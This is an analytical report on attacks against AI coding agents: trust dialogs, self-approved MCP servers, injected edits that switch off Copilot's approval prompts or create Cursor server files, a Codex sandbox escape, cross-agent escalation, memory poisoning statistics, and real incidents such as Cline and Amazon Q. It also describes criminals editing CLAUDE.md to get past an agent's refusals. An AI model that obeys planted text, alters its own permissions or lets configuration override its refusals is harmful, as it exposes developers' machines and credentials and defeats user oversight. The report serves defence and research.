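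A reviewer could easily overlook this because the settings file contains no hook or server, only a list of folders that looks like ordinary developer configuration. Other environment variables can make Bash, Node.js or Python load an attacker's code the next time one of them starts. Datadog argues that a list of forbidden variables will always be incomplete, because any program can treat a value in its environment as something to execute.

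Anthropic has since restricted this route, but only on Windows. Since a change in November 2026, Claude Code on Windows has ignored relative folder names, which depend on the current folder, when it looks for programs that it starts itself, such as Git. Datadog's demonstration used a relative name because it works wherever the developer puts the project. With a full name, the attacker would have to guess the project's location. The folders in the demonstration suggest that it ran on a Mac, where the change does not apply.

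Datadog's tests make a good case that manual review is not enough, although the company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a product that monitors coding agents. If a reviewer misses even one setting that can run a program, the repository's author can use it to run code. Datadog recommends treating the decision to trust a project like the decision to run its setup script. Criminals have already used start-up hooks in attacks.

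### The dispute over consent

Adversa's demonstration repository, which Utevsky tested on Claude Code in spring 2026, also ran its program only after the developer accepted the trust dialog. The whole program could be in the file that declared the MCP server, so a reviewer or scanner looking for suspicious scripts would find none.

Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability. According to Utevsky, the company regarded the trust dialog as the security boundary for a project's configuration, and held that a user who accepts it consents to everything in that configuration. CVE-2025-59536 broke this boundary because the server started before the user answered. In Adversa's demonstration, the server started afterwards, so the boundary worked as intended.

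Utevsky objects that the dialog does not give users enough information to consent, though he does not contest where Anthropic put the boundary. An earlier version warned that the project's MCP file could execute code and offered a choice to trust the folder with its servers disabled. The version he tested asked, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It explained that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here", but did not mention servers or list what would start. The word "here" is misleading because a server runs with all the developer's privileges and can read her login keys and other projects.

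Anthropic's position makes sense for a developer who intends to run the project anyway. To fix the login bug, she or the agent will probably run the tests. The repository's author wrote those too, and they can do as much damage as an MCP server, so removing the server declaration is not enough to protect her from a hostile author.

People also open repositories they do not plan to run. A developer may want the agent to explain the code or check whether it is safe to use. In manual mode, the client would ask before running the tests, so she could still change her mind after looking at the project. If the project starts its own server, the code has already run by the time the agent can inspect anything, so she has to answer the dialog without the agent's help.

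Utevsky also argues that Anthropic treats similar risks inconsistently. In the version he tested, a project that requested bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, triggered the red warning, and pressing Enter exited the program. A project that approved its own MCP servers triggered no warning beyond the general trust dialog, which defaulted to "Yes". Yet the server runs immediately, without the model, whereas bypass mode does nothing until the model requests a tool call. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the system, and that the red warning was an additional layer of defence on one of them.

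Utevsky is right that the server is the more immediate danger, but he goes too far in calling it strictly more dangerous. A self-approved server empowers the repository's author, while the bypass mode also empowers anyone whose text the agent reads later, such as a stranger who filed a bug report. Both justify a clear warning.

Neither company presents a study of what users think they are accepting. The closest evidence is from 2025, when Check Point's security researchers read the dialog and wrongly expected a further prompt. That dialog had different wording, and one misunderstanding does not show how common such misunderstandings are. Still, most users probably know less about these attacks than the researchers did and spend less time reading the dialog.

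### Four dialogs compared

Adversa repeated its test on the command-line versions of Gemini, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In all four clients, a project's MCP server started once the user accepted the prompt, and acceptance was the default. Utevsky found that the dialogs differed in how much information they showed the user.

| Client, as tested by May 2026 | Mentions MCP servers | Lists the servers |
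|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

The row for Claude Code now needs qualification, because Anthropic describes the separate approval prompt for project servers mentioned in the first section. But Anthropic says the client ignores a repository's approval of its own servers "in an untrusted folder", which implies that the approval counts once the developer trusts the folder. Adversa's demonstration relied on that setting. A careful repository author may therefore still be able to prevent the separate prompt from appearing. The rows for Cursor and Copilot describe the clients as of May and may be out of date.

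Gemini CLI has the most informative dialog. According to its *Trusted Folders* documentation, the client scans the project before asking whether the user trusts it, and lists its custom commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and any settings that override the user's own. It flags dangerous settings, such as those that approve tools automatically or turn off the sandbox. A user who declines can still work in a restricted mode, in which the client ignores the project's settings and environment files, does not connect to MCP servers and asks before running any tool. A developer can therefore inspect an unfamiliar repository without letting it start a program.

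However, Gemini CLI leaves folder trust off by default, so users see this dialog only after enabling the feature in the settings. Adversa's favourable result is therefore weak evidence that the client protects someone who has just installed it.

A list in the dialog is also useful only if the user can understand it. A server called "linter" looks like an ordinary code-checking tool, and users can't tell from the name what command it runs. Even if the dialog shows the command, users may not see all of it. Utevsky describes a later attack in which a link opened Cursor's dialog for installing an MCP server, with a command so long that the harmful part scrolled out of view. With Datadog's Git substitute, a dialog could accurately report a change to PATH, but few users would realise that this meant a program was about to run.

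### Automated build systems

Software teams often use automated build systems to test or review each proposed change on a machine called a runner, and some teams now run coding agents there. Nobody is at the runner to answer a trust dialog. Anthropic describes the dialog as part of interactive sessions, and an August 2026 version of its security guidance stated that Claude Code disables trust verification in non-interactive mode.

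Adversa tested Anthropic's official tool for running Claude Code in GitHub's build system. The tool approves a project's MCP servers automatically, so an attacker needs only the file that declares one. In a repository Adversa owned, the agent's client started the declared server, which within seconds sent all the runner's environment variables to an outside address, including a secret the researchers had planted to demonstrate the leak. In a real project, the variables might include cloud credentials or keys for publishing the software.

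The attack is also easier when a build system runs the agent on every proposed change. The attacker only has to add an MCP declaration to a pull request, whereas on a developer's machine he has to get someone to open a hostile repository and accept the dialog. Anyone who may propose changes to a public project could try this, although what he gains depends on which proposals the team lets the system process and what credentials the runner holds. Utevsky recommends running the agent only on changes that someone has reviewed.

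Anthropic's argument about consent is weakest when the agent runs in a build system on a pull request. The person who set up the build system chose to run the agent there before the pull request existed, so treating that choice as consent would mean she agreed to configuration that strangers had not written yet. A developer facing the trust dialog can at least look at the repository first.

Gemini CLI handles this case more cautiously if the operator has enabled folder trust. In an untrusted folder, the client stops with an error unless the operator explicitly tells it to skip the check. Skipping the check trusts everything in the folder for that session, so an operator who skips it for all pull requests also trusts any hostile ones.

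The same configuration does less damage on a machine that holds little of value. Anthropic applies a repository's committed settings, including hooks, in most of its cloud sessions that use a single repository. These sessions run on a fresh copy of the project in an isolated virtual machine, usually with limited network access, and Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside that machine. A hostile hook could still run and tamper with the project, but it would not have access to the private keys and other projects on a developer's own computer.

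## How can an injection change an agent's settings or memory?

A stranger who files a bug report can only give the model text to read, whereas the repository's author can also write settings that the client applies. This difference shrinks once the agent can edit files. If the stranger uses the bug report to get the model to change a settings file, the client applies the new setting as though the developer had chosen it. The attacker has to mislead the model only once, because the setting stays in force until somebody finds and reverses it, however well the model behaves afterwards.

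### Copilot and the approval setting

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found this weakness (CVE-2025-53773) in GitHub Copilot's agent for Microsoft's VS Code editor. He explains in *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without asking, and that it wrote each change straight to disk instead of offering it for review. The same folder could hold a settings file for the editor, and one experimental setting in that file turned off all of Copilot's approval prompts.

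1. The attacker plants instructions in something Copilot will read, such as a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue. Rehberger used a source file because it was the easiest to test.
2. The developer asks Copilot about the file. The model follows the planted text and adds the setting to the project's settings file, creating the file if it does not exist.
3. The setting takes effect immediately, so Copilot stops asking for approval.
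4. The model follows the rest of the text and requests a terminal command, which Copilot runs unchecked.

Rehberger's command opened the calculator. He also showed that an attacker could use the same method to download malware and take remote control of the machine.

Copilot would normally have asked for approval before running the command in the last step, and the developer could have refused. The edit to the settings file removed this protection, and Copilot made that edit without asking because it treated the file like any other in the project. Maloyan and Namiot add that the planted text can present the edit as the recommended configuration for fixing an issue, which sounds like ordinary work. They also note that the setting stays in place after the attack. Any later injection, including one by a different attacker, can then run commands without the developer's approval.

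Rehberger gives no success rate. A version with invisible characters worked several times, but he calls it unreliable because models often refused it and VS Code usually flagged the characters.

He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August updates. According to Maloyan and Namiot, turning on automatic approval now requires an explicit action by the user. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10 and recorded no exploitation, according to the ratings reproduced in STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025).

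When Microsoft asked for more information, Rehberger named two other targets besides the approval setting. These were the file that defines the editor's automated tasks and the one that declares MCP servers, both of which can cause code to run. He also warned that an attacker's program could copy the planted text into other projects on the machine. Colleagues who downloaded those projects would then expose their own agents to it.

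### A new server in Cursor

According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail*, versions of Cursor before 1.3.9 required approval to edit a dotfile but not to create one. Dotfiles, whose names start with a dot, usually hold configuration. A developer who had never set up an MCP server for a project was therefore more exposed than one who had, because the agent could create the missing MCP configuration file without approval.

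Aim Labs, which also discovered EchoLeak, found the flaw. SC Media's *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say* describes its demonstration, in which untrusted text reached Cursor through a connected service such as Slack. The text led the agent to write a configuration file declaring a new MCP server, and Cursor started that server without approval. In an advisory quoted by SecurityWeek, Cursor confirmed that an attacker could "directly execute code by adding it as a new MCP server".

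This attack required fewer steps from the model than the one on Copilot. In Copilot, the model had to change the setting and then request a harmful command. In Cursor, it only had to write a file, and the client would then run the attacker's program on the developer's machine. An attacker could therefore run a program there by posting a message where the agent would read it.

### The sandbox boundary in Codex

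A flaw in Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, let the model's output change the agent's limits without any edit to a settings file. Codex runs commands in a sandbox that should allow writing only in the folder where the user started the session. The model can name a different folder to work in. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat that folder as the writable one, even if it was outside the user's project.

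According to OpenAI's advisory of 19 September 2025, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), the bug let Codex write files and run commands wherever its process had permission, though the sandbox still blocked network access. The advisory describes a programming error, which an outsider would have needed an injection to exploit. But a misled model could have named the developer's home folder, which holds her personal settings and start-up scripts, and changed what her other programs do.

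OpenAI fixed the flaw in Codex 0.39.0. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59532*, Codex now bases the boundary on where the user started the session and resolves the path to its real location before checking it, so an indirect path cannot make a folder outside the project appear to be inside it.

### Agents that share a folder

After Rehberger's reports, some vendors began to require the user's permission before an agent changed its own settings. But developers often use several agents on one project, for example to have one review another's code. Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that Copilot could still write the configuration files of other agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

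In his demonstration, an injection makes Copilot add a malicious server to Claude Code's MCP file. It can also make Copilot add instructions to CLAUDE.md. When the developer next uses Claude Code, it loads the changes and runs the attacker's program. Claude Code can then rewrite Copilot's settings, so removing the changes from one agent may not be enough. Willison (2025) wrote that sensibly designed agents had by then protected their own settings, but that running several together made them vulnerable again.

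Microsoft did not consider the demonstration severe enough for immediate action, but said it might improve its protections. Its position has some logic, since Copilot had written an ordinary file in the project and Claude Code had read its own configuration. To prevent the attack, Copilot would need to recognize the files that matter to every other agent a developer might install. But the developer is still at risk, even though each program followed its own rules. She has probably already trusted the folder, so the trust dialog does not warn her about files added later.

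Claude Code's separate approval prompt for project servers may stop the simplest version of this attack today. But Rehberger also lists a local settings file in which one agent can approve commands for another in advance, without adding a server. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, tried the technique in March 2026, before he knew of Rehberger's work, and found that it still worked even as agents protected their own files better.

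### Text that returns with more authority

An injection can also last if the agent copies it into an instruction file. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 12 clients, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The paper describes each source of text by its content, role and scope. The scope can be one session, one project or all of a user's projects. An attack escalates if text from one source reappears in another with a higher role or a wider scope.

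Suppose the bug report leads the agent to add a sentence to the project's CLAUDE.md. The report entered the context as a tool result, which has the lowest rank, and would have disappeared when the session ended. But the added sentence is loaded in the next session with the same rank as the developer's messages. If the agent had added it to her personal instruction file, it would affect every project she works on.

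Training a model to rank its sources does not help here, just as it does not help with the instruction file in a cloned project, because the client has no record that the sentence came from a stranger. Li, Cui and colleagues built working attacks against all 12 clients, using current models such as GPT-5.5. Some vendors, including those of Codex and Gemini CLI, have released new versions to reduce the risk.

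### Memory that the agent writes itself

Long-term memory works like an instruction file that the agent is supposed to write. It holds facts about the user, preferences and notes on earlier work, and it shapes later sessions before the user has typed anything. In some systems the model saves an entry by calling a memory tool. In others a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and selects what to save.

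In a later session, the client may load all the memory entries into the context, or search for those closest in meaning to the user's request. The agent Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). A sentence from a web page can therefore end up in the system prompt, the highest-priority part of the context. By then the page itself is no longer in the context, and the model treats the sentence as an established fact about the user.

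Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, published by the security company Forcepoint in 2026, describes a hypothetical attack on a company's travel assistant. The assistant opens a web page about flight disruption. Hidden text on the page names a fake firm as the official provider for emergency bookings and includes an instruction to remember this. The browser tool extracts all the text, visible or not, and the assistant saves the claim to its memory. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the fake firm.

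ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reported this as a finding about what agents do, but Faizan calls the example "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". His program uses fixed rules, not a language model, to save certain phrases and print them later. It illustrates the steps but cannot show how often the attack would work on a real assistant.

The text can also reach the assistant through a link. Microsoft (2026) warns that most major assistants accept links that fill in a prompt, so a user who clicks one may submit someone else's instruction to remember something. Coding agents have also been vulnerable to memory poisoning. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* describes MemoryTrap, an attack in which a single poisoned entry in Claude Code's memory could spread to other sessions, users and subagents. The flaw has since been fixed.

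### How often poisoned memories work

The high success rates first reported for one memory poisoning attack came largely from idealised settings, according to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026). The attack's inventors claimed to store their text in the agent's memory over 95% of the time and to succeed over 70% of the time on most datasets.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tests a more realistic attacker, who can only plant text in a document that the assistant reads. The attack succeeds if the assistant stores a false memory from that text, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. To develop the attack, one language model proposed wordings for the planted text and another explained why they had failed, until they produced a template that worked for many documents and false memories. The researchers then measured storage,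 retrieval and action separately. The table gives their results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it uploads files, when the later request was on a related subject.

| Model | Stored the memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
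| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Multiplying the three rates gives a rough chance that the whole attack works, from about 4% for Claude to 79% for GPT-5.4. Pulipaka and colleagues report lower rates for complete attacks, between 3.0% and 66.0%. Claude's advantage comes almost entirely from refusing to store the false memory. Once the memory was stored, Claude still acted on it more than half the time.

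The client also affects whether a false memory is stored. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer when the researchers presented documents and the memory tool to it in the way Claude's or Gemini's software does. The subject of the later request mattered even more, since the assistants retrieved only 13% to 18% of these memories when the request was unrelated to them. A false memory is therefore most useful to an attacker when it concerns something the user often does.

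Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the false memories, and Kimi stored 22. These attacks had already succeeded in the main experiments, so the results confirm that the method works on real products but are weak evidence of how often a new attack would succeed.

The design of the memory system also matters. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added hostile text to a single tool result, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks in new sessions. They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, first using plain wording and then wording that another model had refined for each system. The table shows how often the text affected at least one later task.

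| Memory system | Plain wording | Refined wording | Memory already full of other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |

The last column comes from a separate test that mixed task types, so it does not isolate the effect of a full memory. But when the memory also held about 50 earlier conversations, the systems retrieved the text much less often than in the same mixed tasks without those conversations.

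With plain wording, four of the five systems stored some form of the hostile text in over 97% of runs, so most of the difference between systems arose later. A-MEM searches whole notes from past sessions and returned the text in 90% of later tasks. Graphiti returned it in 33%, because it returns short facts about how things are related, and these often left out the hostile instruction.

Monitoring only the session in which the text arrives would miss many of these attacks. With refined wording, the agent using Mem0 carried out the attacker's goal in that first session in 9.7% of runs and in at least one later session in 39.8%. Part of the gap is because the later sessions offered more opportunities. An agent that acts on a poisoned memory may also record what it did as a new memory, so deleting the original entry can leave copies behind.

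### Why the agent can still write these files

These cases all suggest that an agent should not be able to change what governs it. This is feasible for permissions and sandbox boundaries. OpenAI's fix for Codex sets the boundary based on the folder the user chose, regardless of any folder the model chooses. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a broader design, CapScope, in which the client controls tool calls and keeps a separate store of permissions for each agent session. CapScope treats instruction files, skills and tool output as untrusted, even when the client loads them automatically.

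The rule is much harder to apply inside a project, because editing project files is the agent's job. A developer may want the agent to add a tool server, write a hook or update CLAUDE.md. Rehberger's most practical suggestion is for agents to at least ask before writing to any file or folder whose name starts with a dot. Users could then have stopped the Copilot and Cursor attacks by refusing, but the check would not cover CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or the scripts that a project's hooks run. Asking before every edit that might matter would constantly interrupt the developer.

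Asking the user for approval also has a weakness. In *From Approval to Abuse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that text planted in a repository can lead an agent to request a standing permission that seems plausible but is dangerously broad.

Memory is even harder to protect because an agent needs to be able to write to it. Faizan proposes that the client restrict what is stored by recording each entry's source and giving the entry a risk score. The client can then reject doubtful entries or ask the user to confirm them. Such rules can easily become too strict. In his simulation, an entry that the user has not confirmed starts with 25 points, and a single word such as "booking" adds another 25, which is enough for rejection. A harmless note that the user prefers booking morning flights would therefore be rejected.

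Pulipaka and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt not to form memories from outside content. A simple version barely helped GPT-5.4, which still stored 96.8% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs. A version refined by repeated testing reduced GPT-5.4's rate to zero and Kimi K2.6's to 6.2%. When the researchers adapted the attack to the new prompt, Kimi's rate rose to 64.6%.

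## Have attackers used these routes?

Researchers carried out almost all the attacks described so far, mostly on their own accounts and machines, to show what was possible. Text that attackers have planted where an agent might read it is now easy to find, but it shows only that someone hoped to influence an agent, not that any agent obeyed. There have also been incidents in which an attack reached a real product or its users, but confirmed harm is rare and often less clear than the headlines suggest.

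### Planted text on the public web

In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. The researchers first looked for phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were articles explaining prompt injection. The researchers then had Google's Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand.

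Some of the remaining texts instructed an assistant to change its tone or add useful context to its summary of the page. Others promoted a business or were meant to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A few were meant to steal data or delete the files on the user's machine, but these were crude and mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

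Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few pages or a few thousand. The company expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because agents can now do more and attackers can automate their work.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages (about eight pages in a million), all on 285 sites. The sites' own operators had written 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% came from people who supplied content such as job advertisements. The remaining 1.8% came from comments and other user posts, the closest equivalent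 to the hostile bug report.

Searches of two databases of internet-connected machines raised the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 sites. The table shows their apparent purposes. The rows overlap because one injection can have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by demanding nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restricting the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
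| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a site, product or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class the disruptive texts as offensive. But the site counts in the first two rows add up to far more than 2,042, so at least 1,617 sites must have had both disruptive and protective text. Much of the apparent sabotage therefore probably comes from site owners trying to keep out scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk.

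The number of planted texts is also a poor measure of how many worked. Over half of the site operators' injections in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, which are information a server sends with a page. An agent never receives the headers if its client passes on only the page's text. When Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models, compliance with the injections reached 8% at most, and only in smaller models that received plain text.

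Searching for known phrases also misses more careful attacks, which are more likely to work. For example, the EchoLeak email and the issue in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration both read like ordinary requests. Common Crawl also leaves out private email and most social media.

Defenders also plant text. Khodayari and colleagues counted 598 traps meant to make an AI bot reveal itself, for instance by contacting a particular address. The security company Palo Alto Networks opened an article on injections with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the article's examples.

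### Attempts at fraud

That article, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, describes a scam page that the company's research team found. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. It also contained hidden text stating that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement and repeating the word "APPROVED". The likely target was an AI system that screens advertisements, and Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attempt of its kind. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which the trick worked on a deployed system. The team rates the severity of planted texts by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which ones succeed, so a "critical" rating doesn't mean that anyone suffered damage.

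Two of the ten texts in Forcepoint's report *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) were written to get money. One was a comment in a page's code that gave agents step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. The other used page metadata to direct agents to a donation link. Either could cost a user money if her agent had access to a payment account and followed the instructions, but the report documents no payments or victims.

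Sewani nevertheless concludes that attackers are actively using such texts as weapons, and takes their shared wording as a sign of organised tooling. Copying is a simpler explanation, since anyone can take a well-known phrase from a blog, and Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their study. Some of the ten texts look more like jokes or puzzles than crimes. One asks for a poem about corn. Another, which the report classes as theft of an API key, mentions a "flag", the usual word for the hidden answer in a hacking competition. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

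### A reported fivefold rise

Detections of longer malicious payloads rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, according to the summary of Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). They approached 1% of observed prompts in May, so the March figure was about 0.2%. Check Point, the security company whose researchers found the flaws in Claude Code's start-up, promotes the report with a broader headline, "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months".

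Check Point Research infers the rise in indirect injection from this figure, reasoning that long payloads are more typical of attacks through content and agents. The inference is reasonable, but people also paste long jailbreaks directly into chatbots, and a prompt's length does not show who wrote it or whether the model followed it. *The Config File Your Agent Loads Automatically Is the Next Attack Surface* (Callahan, 2026) repeats the figure without this qualification, as a fivefold increase in indirect injection payloads. The article's byline, "Forkast mind", suggests that an AI wrote it.

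### Criminals who configure their own agents

The configuration layer also helps criminals who run agents themselves. According to Check Point Research, most prefer mainstream commercial models to models they host, although commercial models often refuse criminal work. A configuration file that the agent loads and trusts in every session is now the more lasting way around such refusals. Callahan describes a case from the same report in which an agent refused a task, so its operator added instructions to CLAUDE.md about penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Later sessions loaded those instructions automatically.

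In these cases, the agent's own user writes the instruction file, and the victims are the people whose systems the agent attacks, so checking whether the user trusts the folder doesn't help. The model has to recognise from the file's text that the claimed permission may be false, even though the client presents that text as legitimate guidance.

Criminals also sell tools that save buyers this work. The same report describes phishing kits that contain a language model with a built-in jailbreak. A May bulletin from Check Point Research (2026) mentions stolen API keys, which let attackers use a model at someone else's expense. It also describes a single operator who used commercial AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and run over 5,000 automated commands.

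### The npm packages with session hooks

In May 2026, the security company SafeDep found five malicious packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Their names were similar to those of real packages, and some included copies of the real code. Singh explains in *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* that each contained the same program and a Claude Code settings file. The program ran as soon as a developer installed the package, and the settings file added a hook to run it again at the start of every session.

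OSV's *Malicious code in auth-javascript (npm)* (2026), public record MAL-2026-3648, covers three of the packages, all from one account. It confirms that the program collected environment variables and files from the developer's home folder and sent them to an outside server. Google's open-source security team later linked the package to a campaign named IronWorm. The campaign's malware looks for credentials to cloud services, code repositories and AI tools, and targets a cryptocurrency wallet. It then uses stolen GitHub and npm credentials to spread through the victim's own projects.

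Neither source gives a number of victims or shows that the hook ever ran on anyone's machine. Singh writes that it runs every time the developer opens Claude Code in the affected project, but his cleanup instructions suggest otherwise. They list the settings file inside the installed package's folder, several levels below the project's root, while Claude Code reads project settings from the folder where it starts. The hook should therefore run only if someone starts Claude Code in the package's folder or copies the file into the main project. The theft didn't depend on the hook, since the program had already run during installation.

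Other malware has since used hooks more effectively. According to OSV's *Malicious code in claude-cup (npm)* (2026), the claude-cup package reads stored credentials from every home folder on the machine when the developer first runs it. It also installs hooks that make it read them again whenever Claude Code calls a tool.

Hooks are useful to an attacker because they can outlast the package that installed them. Hive Security points out that hooks written into a project's own settings remain after a developer uninstalls the malicious package. Two less reliable accounts describe larger attacks. In a personal blog post, *323 npm Packages Compromised in 39 Minutes*, Pico reports that a worm released in May 2026 also installed a session hook. Callahan describes a June worm, Miasma, that put configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code into a Microsoft repository, and says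 GitHub disabled 73 repositories in response.

Criminals have also persuaded developers to trust a hostile folder. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign described by Microsoft in which fake recruiters sent developers projects to clone. Once a developer trusted the project, VS Code automatically ran a task that the attackers had included. The campaign didn't need an AI agent, but attackers could use the same approach for the start-up attacks on Claude Code and Codex.

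### The prompt in Amazon's Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for VS Code. In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to its public repository, and Amazon shipped that code to users in version 1.84.0. According to a bulletin from AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, the attacker used the project's build-system access token, which had broader permissions than it needed.

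The code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent and give it a prompt. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the planted commands were intended to delete users' files and cloud resources. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the code ran when the extension started but could not call the agent. The code contained a syntax error, so the agent never received the prompt. AWS stated that the incident had affected no customer resources.

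The case shows that an attacker got a destructive prompt into an official release, but it provides no evidence of how the model would have responded. The ability to ship code in an editor extension was more serious than the prompt, because such code can delete files directly, without an agent. A prompt mainly saves the attacker from working out what is on each machine, and software that scans for malicious code may be less likely to flag it.

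### Cline

Cline, another coding agent, has a public repository where anyone can report a problem. In December 2025, its developers set up an automated job in which Claude read each new issue and drafted a response. Any GitHub user could trigger the job, and Claude could run commands on the machine. Security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that this could let an outsider publish software as Cline, and he describes the route in *Clinejection*.

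1. The attacker opens an issue whose title claims that a tool has failed and asks the agent to install a helper package first.
2. The agent installs the package, which immediately runs the attacker's code. The model has no chance to inspect that code.
3. The code fills a cache, a store of files that the project's automated jobs share. GitHub discards the legitimate files to make room, and the attacker puts altered ones in their place.
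4. The nightly release job loads the altered files. They run with access to the tokens that Cline uses to publish its software, and send them to the attacker.

The job placed the issue's title, written by a stranger, directly in Claude's prompt. A model trained to distrust tool output would have had little reason to discount the title, because it arrived as part of the task. Khan tried the first two steps on his own copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time, though he does not say how many times he tried. The same model had resisted most of the plainly harmful instructions in the Skill-Inject tests, but a request to install a tool looks much more like ordinary work.

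Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline acted only after he published it on 9 February. The company removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) admits that the company deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens.

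On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes another blog's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. That figure doesn't support the headline's claim about 4,000 machines, because automated systems also download packages and one person may download a package several times.

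According to Rizwan, the release delivered no malicious code, and the attacker took no user data. But users received an agent they had not asked for, and the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware.

The attacker probably obtained the token through prompt injection, but this is less certain, and nobody has publicly proved it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states that someone found Khan's test before he published it and used it against Cline's agent. Khan found failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February that suggest someone had tampered with the cache, possibly with a tool Khan himself had written. But he says it is unclear whether they got in through the issue-handling agent, which he considers only the most obvious path. Rizwan explains how the attack could work but does not identify a hostile issue.

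### An insider changes Grok's system prompt

Maloyan and Namiot assume in their ranking of attackers that none of them can alter the system prompt, but an insider may be able to. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company.

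The confirmed harm was to Grok's public answers, and xAI reported no theft of data. The instruction came from the highest-priority source, so protection had to come from controls on who could edit the prompt. xAI promised stricter review of changes and began publishing Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can check them if the published text matches what the model receives.

### How these incidents became public

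Outsiders could discover each of these incidents without access to a victim's machine. Users saw Grok's replies, and anyone can scan npm packages. Khan found the signs of tampering because Cline's build records were public. BeyondMachines reports that the attacker in the Amazon case contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what the attacker called Amazon's "AI security theater", and that AWS first acknowledged the incident in its bulletin of 23 July 2025.

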